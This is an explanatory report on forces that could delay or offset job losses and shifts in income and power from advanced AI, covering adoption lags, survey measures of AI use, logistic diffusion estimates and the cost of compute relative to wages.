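# What could delay or offset economic and political disruption from advanced AI

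## What disruption means, and how delay differs from offset

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft contracts, answer customers and analyse accounts, work that employers used to pay only people to do. Economists and AI developers disagree about where this leads. Some expect mass unemployment within a few years, others expect a slow rise in productivity like the one electricity brought, and others expect more jobs than before. Much of the disagreement is about what could delay or prevent job losses: slow adoption by firms, the cost of computing power, tasks that AI does badly, new demand for human labour, law, and politics. Some of these forces could only delay the harm to workers, while others could permanently reduce it.

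Disruption means a large change in employment, in the distribution of income and power, or in political order that comes faster than people and institutions can adjust to it. Because speed is part of the definition, much depends on whether a force gives people more time to adjust and on how they use it.

### Jobs, tasks and the labour share

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, a September 2026 explainer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a nurse as its example. She draws blood, sorts incoming patients by urgency, charts vital signs and orders supplies. AI may take over the charting and ordering altogether, and it can help her draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. Her job changes, but that alone doesn't determine whether the hospital needs fewer nurses.

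AI complements a worker's labour if more AI makes her work more valuable, and substitutes for it if more AI makes her less needed. The same system can do both. If AI reduces the time a nurse spends on paperwork, she can look after more patients. This makes her more valuable to a hospital with a waiting list, but a hospital with a fixed number of patients then needs fewer nurses.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Anthropic puts it at about 60 cents of each dollar in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

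Advanced AI could cause three kinds of disruption. Employment disruption means that people lose work, or never find a first job, because a machine does the task. Distributional disruption means that income and wealth move from people who live on wages to people who own the machines. Political disruption changes who has influence over a government and what a government can do to its citizens.

Employment and the distribution of income can change separately. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the explainer, models the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the substantial scenario, unemployment stays within its historical range, but the labour share falls by almost four points. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers,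 professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher. Output is about a third larger, but total pay, calculated as output times the labour share, is about $20 trillion in 2030, roughly the same as without AI. More or less all of the extra $11 trillion in output goes to the owners of capital.

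### From capability to political influence

AI affects politics through the labour market in a series of steps, and a delay at any step delays the ones after it. First, a developer trains a model with the capability to do some piece of work. The developer or another firm then turns that capability into a product, with access to the right files and a way of catching errors. Employers adopt the product, but much of the gain comes only after they reorganise jobs, data systems and lines of responsibility around it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. As firms reorganise, their demand for labour changes, which in turn changes employment and wages. Most people's income comes from wages, and income affects political influence.

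The step from losing income to losing influence is the least obvious. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Governments that depend on taxes on wages, and employers who need staff to turn up, have reasons to keep ordinary people reasonably content. If machines did the work, those reasons would weaken, though it is unclear by how much. Pensioners do little paid work and still have a lot of influence at elections, so a loss of wages need not bring an equal loss of influence.

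AI capability can also lead to power more directly, without first affecting the labour market. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about an automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders where trained soldiers might refuse, and about AI surveillance that infers the private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. A state could acquire either while offices kept hiring as usual, so slow adoption by employers offers no protection against them.

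### What AI can do in late 2026

AI capabilities are high but very uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them "jagged", since leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Results on office work depend heavily on the test. GDPval, an OpenAI test, uses tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than the human answers 83 per cent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system that month matched the human standard on 4.17 per cent of projects. These figures go out of date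 quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

### The forecast of fast disruption

In the best-known forecast of fast disruption, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he repeated the same share of jobs and timeframe but wrote that AI would "disrupt" the jobs, which is a weaker claim than wiping them out. He added that AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years. So Amodei himself expects the labour market to trail the technology, possibly by several years.

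Amodei's emphasis has shifted since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei spoke of people doing the remaining tenth of a job with ten times the productivity. In a June essay he returned to lasting job loss, calling "significant enduring job loss" a "decent possibility" that may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human cognition. This is much more hedged than the headline number. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect on the US labour market so far.

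Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic who was speaking for himself, went further in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'*, he expects AI to match or exceed top human experts in nearly every field by around the end of 2027, and almost everyone to become permanently unemployed at some later point. Workers would lose their current jobs, move briefly into new ones and then find almost nothing left to do.

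Tawil calls people who hold views of this sort the alarmed, and sets them beside two other camps, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect AI to substitute for a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade, and their case needs three premises to be true together:

- **Capability.** Within a decade or sooner, AI systems will be able to do the vast majority of the tasks in most white-collar professions.
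- **Rapid adoption.** Employers will prefer these systems and lay off large numbers of people as a result. The systems cost less for many tasks, run around the clock and need no health insurance.
- **Few new jobs.** New work will not make up for what AI automates. Earlier machines changed particular trades over decades and left people clear things to do beside them, whereas AI threatens junior staff in many fields at once.

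Tawil illustrates the shortage of new work with a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Productivity rises and employment falls. This outcome is likely where demand is roughly fixed, and much less likely where a lower price brings in many more customers.

The patient dispute the pace, expecting AI to displace and complement labour over several decades because the systems fail at long and complex work, make errors that people have to check for, and fit badly into existing organisations. The excited think AI will create more work than it eliminates because employers will rebuild jobs around what only people can do, savings will be spent elsewhere, and new kinds of business will appear. Some of them, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about, while others, such as the economist David Autor, think it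 is possible only if institutions push AI towards uses that help workers.

Both of the calmer accounts involve people checking AI's output. The patient camp expects this to slow adoption, while the excited camp counts it among the new jobs. If AI became reliable enough to go unchecked, both the obstacle to adoption and the jobs would disappear. Tawil allows for something like this when he writes that the camps could be right in sequence, with friction slowing adoption until a research breakthrough removes it and the alarmed or the excited suddenly turn out to be right.

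### Delay, offset, redirection and reversal

A force delays disruption if it changes when the effect comes but not its final size. It offsets disruption if it makes up for part or all of the harm, so that the final effect is smaller. The test is whether the effect would return in full if the force were later removed.

Suppose a shortage of chips keeps firms from running AI as widely as they would like. If firms automate everything they would have automated anyway once new factories end the shortage, the shortage has only delayed the disruption. But if some office workers train as electricians during the shortage, their training offsets part of the harm, because they keep their new skills after the shortage ends and automation then does less harm than it would have done without the delay.

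A force can also redirect disruption, so that it affects different people or takes a different form. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI lowers the demand for cognitive labour. This leads to fewer jobs if firms are slow to cut wages, while more of the effect falls on pay if they cut wages readily. In that model, a rule that protected wages would therefore cause some people to lose their jobs.

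Reversal is stronger than offset, since the people who looked likely to lose end up better off than before. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that took up industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and raised employment by 23 per cent, because they used the machines to make new products. (A firm can grow at its competitors' expense, so this is evidence of reversal inside firms, and it leaves open whether Finland as a whole gained jobs.)

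Income support is hard to classify with the test. If a government withdrew a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, the harm from lost wages would return in full, so under a strict reading of the test the payment is only a delay. But unlike a chip shortage, the payment has no natural end and lasts until a legislature repeals it. Income support therefore counts as an offset for as long as its recipients have enough political influence to keep it, and losing their wages may weaken that influence.

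Amodei wants to both delay and offset disruption. His essay says policy should buy time by slowing job loss and by providing for the people it affects. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs would slow job loss. If demand for labour fell permanently, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework released with the essay, matches responses to three levels of disruption: unemployment of roughly 5 per cent, of 10 per cent, and beyond any precedent. Money would replace only part of what people lose with a job, and Amodei ranks meaning, purpose and agency above money.

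### Twenty per cent of jobs, over five years or twenty-five

A delay can become an offset when it slows job losses to below the rate at which workers retire. If AI eliminates 200 jobs in a workforce of 1,000 over 5 years, 40 jobs go each year, or 4 per cent of the original number. Over 25 years, the same loss is 8 jobs a year, or 0.8 per cent. Assuming for simplicity that working lives last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, 25 people, or 2.5 per cent, retire each year.

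On the fast path, employers would have to dismiss 15 people a year, 75 in all, even if they stopped hiring completely. On the slow path, retirements outnumber lost jobs by three to one, so employers need not dismiss anyone and can hire 17 people a year. For people already in work, the delay has become an offset, because those whom a faster change would have displaced have retired by then, and a later acceleration cannot displace them.

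A slower pace shifts the loss of jobs from people who hold them to young people who have yet to get one. Either way, the economy ends up with 200 fewer of the old jobs. On the slow path, 8 newcomers a year who would once have got one of those jobs need other work, and whether they find it depends on new work appearing. A slow pace also doesn't by itself return to workers any income that has gone to the owners of the machines.

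Job changes help less than one might expect. Far more people change employer in a year than retire, and a shrinking firm can avoid dismissals by not replacing those who leave. But each person who leaves takes a job elsewhere that somebody else might have had. Moving into growing occupations helps more, but it is slow. According to Anthropic, most job seekers in normal times find work fairly quickly, but many people take a long time to change occupation.

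Losses will not be evenly spread either. Anthropic classes 62 per cent of US workers as knowledge workers. If all 200 jobs came from that group, it would lose 6.4 per cent of its jobs a year on the fast path and 1.3 per cent on the slow one. The slow rate is still below the assumed rate of retirement. But an occupation that lost nine jobs in ten over 25 years would shrink by 3.6 per cent of its original size each year, so even the slow path would mean dismissals or moves to other work. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive employment falls by 4 per cent by 2030, or about 1 per cent a year.

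More time can also change how the gains are divided. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard growth models, firms can always build more machines in the long run, so the return on capital returns to its usual level and the productivity gains go to wages. Between now and 2030, the supply of capital cannot keep up as easily, so its owners take a larger share. If AI spread more slowly, investment would have time to catch up, and the delay would also produce some offset through higher pay. This works only while there is still valuable work that needs people. Their model assumes there is, because it lets AI do cognitive tasks but leaves out rapid advances in robotics. That assumption fails in Lin's forecast, where new roles close soon after they open.

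## The lag between what AI can do and how widely it is used

How much time people get to adjust depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the whole economy, including the reorganisation that makes it useful. Diffusion comes after inventing a method, such as the large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and turning it into a product. It also requires more than people trying the product. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question and never opens it again has used AI, but her firm works exactly as before. In *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, a survey of small and medium-sized businesses by the trade publication PYMNTS, 88 per cent had used AI but only 44 per cent used it frequently.

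### The case for decades

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They argue that AI methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products move at different speeds. Products for consequential work have to be reliable, which takes a long time to achieve, and organisations change slowly. They conclude that the economic effects will take decades, however fast the research goes.

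The gap between methods and products is clearest in law. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam. But practising law is different from answering exam questions, and work such as preparing a court filing has no single correct answer to test against. People may also leave a capability unused in a product they already have. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day.

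This gap can close quickly, though. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the type of model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply without users having to learn anything new. General models also make some product development almost unnecessary. As Narayanan and Kapoor grant, building a translation program is now relatively trivial.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably the capability-reliability gap. Their argument rests on examples where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tests overstated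 how well the tool could predict the condition. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

Safety concerns may delay AI less in most office work than in driving or treating sepsis, because mistakes are easier to fix. If an AI system writes a poor product description, somebody can rewrite it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models produced output that was usable without edits roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the figure for most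 tasks will be 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, though Mertens and colleagues treat this projection as an upper bound.

Even at the 2030 level, between 3 and 12 of every 100 outputs would be unusable, and a firm that couldn't tell which ones would have to check all 100. Mertens and colleagues find that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Going from 30 per cent to 1 per cent takes about five halvings, or eleven to fourteen years. So where one bad output in a hundred is too many, unreliability alone could delay unsupervised use until the late 2030s. For work that tolerates more errors, current systems may already be good enough. Whole projects are much harder than single tasks, which partly explains the very low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

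### Why factories gained so little from electricity at first

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim that organisations change slowly with the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned shafts and belts running through the building, and each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so they saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to follow the flow of work. That required new buildings, new ways of controlling production, and different hiring and training, since workers now had more autonomy. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so industries had to find it by experiment. The benefits barely appeared in the productivity statistics for nearly forty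 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

Part of that delay has no equivalent in an office, because a firm that wants to use AI needn't wait for its building to wear out, and its staff already have computers and an internet connection. The need to experiment is a closer parallel. Much of what an organisation knows is in people's heads, such as which client needs a phone call before an invoice, and an AI system can't learn this from documents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each sector, and sometimes each organisation, will have to work through this separately.

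Productivity can even appear to fall while firms reorganise. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Suppose a firm with 100 staff makes 100 units a year, and for two years ten of the staff redesign how the firm works instead of making anything. Output falls to 90 units a year, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as output. In the third year all 100 staff return to production and make 115 units. Productivity now looks better than it is, because the statistics leave out the investment that produced the gain. At 15 extra units a year, the firm takes sixteen months from the start of the third year to make up the 20 units it lost.

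The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Executives would report this whether their firms were at the bottom of a J-curve or had found little use for AI. They predict a productivity gain averaging 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which would be a modest upturn.

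These premises give much stronger support to the claim that adoption will trail capability than to any particular number of years. The estimate of "decades" is based on a few earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, that needed expensive equipment before anyone could use them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but the forecast can only be tested against data on adoption.

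### What the adoption surveys count

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The Bureau then began to ask about AI in any business function, including work such as marketing and bookkeeping, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. Under the new question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the start of October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

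The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. It made the change because a presidential order had renamed AI in federal documents (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the next round, 24.2 per cent answered yes, and the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The new name may have confused people, but nobody has established the cause.

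Short stretches of the series can mislead. After a data release in November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* described business adoption as flatlining, and falling sharply at the largest firms. Willison calculates that, under the broader question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI then rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

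Other measures give very different totals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms in the Census figure by their number of employees. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses. A survey linked to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked people about their own use, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote its results for August 2024.

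| Who answered | What the figure counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses, weighted by employees | Used AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | Published Feb 2026 | 69% |
| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme | Business uses AI | Aug 2026 | 86% |
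| The same graduates | AI fully integrated into core operations | Aug 2026 | 15% |
| US adults | Used generative AI | Aug 2024 | 40% |
| US adults | Share of work hours that involved generative AI | Aug 2024 | 0.5–3.5% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts and whom it asks. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the Census figure rises from 18 to 32 per cent when larger firms are given more weight. A question about use in the last two weeks leaves out occasional users, whom a general question can include. The Goldman Sachs results don't describe all small businesses, because they come from owners who signed up for a business course and are probably keener on new tools than owners in general.

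For judging AI's effect on jobs, the share of work hours that involve AI is a better measure than the share of people or firms that use it. In the St. Louis survey, 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5 per cent of work hours. The resulting estimate of the productivity gain, 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, implies that an hour with AI produces a quarter more than an hour without it. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Hours will become a worse measure as AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) spread, because an agent can work for hours on an instruction that took a person a minute to give.

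Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies also depends on how adoption is measured. Forty per cent of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology, and that computers were expensive while chatbots are often free. They also distrust a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. A year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million, and two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work.

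### From 10 to 90 per cent of firms

Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve: slow at first, fast in the middle, then slow again as only reluctant users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share of users at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *r* is the speed. If everyone eventually adopts, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of e^*r* every year. The ratio is 1 to 9 at 10 per cent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so the climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/*r* years. That is about 29 years at a speed of 0.15 a year and about 7 years at 0.6.

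Assuming that every firm eventually uses AI, the Census figures imply an adoption speed of about 0.5 under either wording of the question, although the change in wording raised the level of reported use. At that speed, adoption takes about nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, reaching half of US firms around the end of 2028 and 90 per cent in 2033. Firms' own expectations were, if anything, slightly low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20 to 23 per cent of businesses surveyed between December 2025 and May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months, and the share using it in October was a little above that range.

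Nine years is much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's decades, but it describes firms that use AI at all. Suppose that generative AI was involved in 2 per cent of work hours in August 2024, near the middle of the St. Louis range, and that this share also grows at a speed of 0.5. It would reach 10 per cent in early 2028, half in mid-2032 and 90 per cent in late 2036. Firms could therefore report near-universal use several years before AI had changed most of the work. (This is a rough illustration, because no survey here follows hours over time, and much physical work may never involve AI.)

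The speed of adoption also determines whether retirements can absorb the job losses. The logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where the share of users rises by *r*/4 a year. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 workers, of whom 25 retire each year, AI eliminates 200 jobs in step with its adoption. At a speed of 0.15, AI eliminates 7 or 8 jobs in the worst year, and retirements easily cover them. At the Census speed of 0.5, it eliminates 25, exactly as many as retirements free up. At 0.6, it eliminates 30, and employers have to dismiss people even if they stop hiring. The present speed is therefore close to the point above which the lag would only postpone dismissals, not prevent them. The margin is wider if the work itself changes more slowly than the number of firms using AI grows.

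### Whether AI can shorten its own lag

All of these projections assume that AI will spread at a constant speed, but AI could itself change that speed. *Lab vs. Life*, technologist Steve Newman's Second Thoughts article on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, includes among its replies the possibility that AI will adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced employers to rearrange jobs around them. A capable agent could read a company's files, write the code that connects its systems and ask staff about anything that isn't written down. AI could then do the kind of installation work that took factories decades.

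Agents have become more independent. Google claimed in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. But writing an operating system requires far less knowledge of a particular workplace than running a firm's payroll does. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit AI into their work, which suggests that the systems still need people to set them up.

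AI also arrives inside software that firms already own. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey use features built into programs such as QuickBooks and Microsoft 365, while only 18 per cent use agents. Nearly three quarters spend less than $100 a month or use free tools, so price is not holding most of them back, although computing costs matter more for heavy use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant delivery removes a step that slowed earlier technologies, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to decide what to use a feature for and change their habits. Nearly all the owners surveyed use AI, but only 15 per cent have fully integrated it into their core operations, which suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are right so far.

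New firms could avoid the problem of reorganising. A company that starts with AI has no old routines to replace, and if its costs are lower it can take customers from firms that are slow to change. If such newcomers began with 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 64 per cent after six years, even if no established firm changed at all. Growth like this is rare, and a newcomer still needs customers who trust it and, in fields like law and medicine, a licence. There is faint evidence that new firms are taking this route. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use at younger firms, and in Willison's figures businesses with one to four employees use AI slightly more (23.3 per cent) than those with five to nine (21.1 per cent). But small firms aren't necessarily new, and higher AI use doesn't show that a firm is winning customers.

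The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, treats AI that improves itself as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a better system doesn't remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in the delay. This argument is convincing for hospitals and government agencies, where laws and public institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted. It is weaker for a marketing agency or a software company, where most of the obstacles are inside the firm and a competitor can operate without them. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does become able to improve itself.

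If AI were shortening its own lag, the adoption speed would keep rising from year to year. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, finds that growth under the old Census question steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. A logistic curve gets steeper at that stage anyway, though by less than this, and Poleg calls the date of the break exploratory. The results since November 2025 show no further acceleration. Other evidence would be more direct:

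- The time between buying an AI product and relying on it every day would fall with each new generation of models, and suppliers would send fewer engineers to each customer.
- The share of firms with AI in their core operations would catch up with the share that uses it at all.
- Young firms would take sales from older ones in the same trade while employing fewer people for each dollar of revenue.

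If AI itself removes the lag, the lag could also end as suddenly as Tawil suggests. Most businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey already have AI tools and staff who use them, so a system reliable enough to run their core operations could spread among them much faster than the first chatbots did. Job losses that slow adoption had delayed for years might then happen within a year or two, too fast for retirements to absorb.

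## The cost and scarcity of computing power

An AI system reliable enough to handle a firm's core operations still costs money to run. Every answer uses compute, meaning chips and the electricity that powers them. Even a firm with the right tools and willing staff will still pay people to do a task if they cost less than the AI system.

### When AI is cheaper than a person

A firm saves money by giving a task to AI only if compute, checking and failed attempts together cost less than the wage. Let *c* be the cost of compute for one attempt, *k* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *W* the cost of having a person do the task. AI is cheaper if:

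(*c* + *k*) / *p* < *W*

Suppose a firm pays a person $300 for a task that takes five hours at $60 an hour. An attempt by AI costs $40 in compute and $30 to check, and half of all attempts succeed. The firm needs two attempts on average, so a success costs $140 and the firm uses AI. If compute cost $200 an attempt, a success would cost $460 and the firm would keep using the person. The break-even price of compute is $120 an attempt.

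The cost of checking AI's work can matter as much as the cost of compute. If each check took two and a half hours of the same person's time, or $150, AI would save nothing even with free compute. The formula also leaves out failures that checks miss, so it understates the cost of AI where a missed mistake does harm.

High compute prices protect low-paid workers better than well-paid ones. The same five hours of work cost $100 for someone earning $20 an hour, and the break-even price is only $20 an attempt. If an attempt costs $40, that worker keeps a task that a colleague earning $60 an hour would lose.

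### Whether mass automation would price itself out

Citadel Securities (2026) argues that the cost of compute puts a natural limit on job losses. It reasons that replacing white-collar workers would take orders of magnitude more compute than firms use today, so rapid automation would push up the price of compute. Firms would stop replacing workers once an extra unit of compute cost more than the labour it replaced. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with a commercial interest in the markets it writes about, and it states that its note is not investment research, but each premise of its argument is still worth testing.

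The last premise is the substitution condition. The first is plausible for long, complex work, but Citadel Securities gives no estimate of how much compute mass automation would need. The second, that demand raises the price, depends on how quickly supply can grow. In the short run the number of chips is fixed, and recent prices fit the claim fairly well. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a later note from the same firm, reports that AI spending per employee rose 49 per cent in July 2026 among the top 1 per cent of firms by that measure, and 9 per cent at the median firm. The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell 41 per cent from its May peak, then rose 20 per cent from its June low. The newer B200 rented for about $6.17 an hour, above its May peak.

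These price movements are much smaller than the argument requires. In the example, the price of compute would have to triple, from $40 to $120 an attempt, before the task went back to the person. High rents for compute also encourage the construction of data centres. Citadel Securities itself counts about 2,800 planned in the United States and puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP. As that capacity opens, tasks that were too expensive to automate become worth automating. The price of compute can therefore delay substitution, but only for as long as supply lags behind demand.

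### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

AI suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Flight reports that token prices, weighted by usage, fell 40 per cent between the end of June and mid-August 2026. In the example, if each attempt used as many tokens as before, compute would fall from $40 to $24 an attempt, and a success would cost $108 instead of $140. But if each attempt used two thirds more tokens, the saving would disappear.

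In April, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) argued that compute rises with the square of a task's complexity, because an agent has to keep processing a growing history of instructions, intermediate results and documents. It cited Uber's chief technology officer, who said in mid-April that AI spending had already exceeded his budget. If that budget was meant to last the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. The overspending doesn't show that AI had become more expensive than people, because Uber's staff may have found more uses for it.

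By August, Flight had inferred that the cost of a useful unit of work was falling. Customers were switching to cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, apparently without losing much useful output. In contrast, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, wrote that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. They pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. The best AI scored 16 per cent on it in August 2025, against an average human score of 62 per cent, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. Models have since become much better at such puzzles, so the score is a poor guide to late 2026.

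The disagreement is partly about which tasks to count. The cost of a given task can fall while the average bill per task rises, because people give AI longer and harder work as models improve. Jobs built around fixed tasks are threatened as AI gets cheaper at those tasks, while the high cost of using AI for long projects protects the people who do that work. To settle the question, researchers would need to track the cost of the same tasks over several years, including failed attempts and the time spent checking results. Flight's evidence covers token prices and total spending, which can't distinguish a fall in the cost of a task from a change in what people ask AI to do.

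### What the computer-vision studies found

The most detailed estimates of the cost of automating whole tasks come from computer vision, software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would have to be to do them. They then estimated what it would cost to build, run and maintain such a system over five years. Only 23 per cent of the pay for these tasks went to work that firms could profitably automate.

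"Beyond AI Exposure", a 2024 paper on computer vision, gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system costs. A small firm can't spread the fixed cost of building a system over enough work. If the system cost $1 million over five years, one bakery would save about $72,000 in that time, so at least 14 bakeries would have to share the system for it to pay for itself.

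*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by letting firms choose how accurate a system to build. A firm could then automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, which is often the cheapest choice because accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. For a task with 500 possible categories, a small system replaces 35 per cent of the labour. Replacing 75 per cent takes four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large.

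The results depend overwhelmingly on how many firms share a system:

| One system serves | Share of pay for vision tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| A single firm | 10.8% |
| A narrow industry group | 96.7% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% |

The 2024 study modelled the choice differently, so the 10.8 per cent doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since then. Even when one system serves the whole economy, the automated work accounts for less than 4 per cent of all US labour pay, since most work isn't visual.

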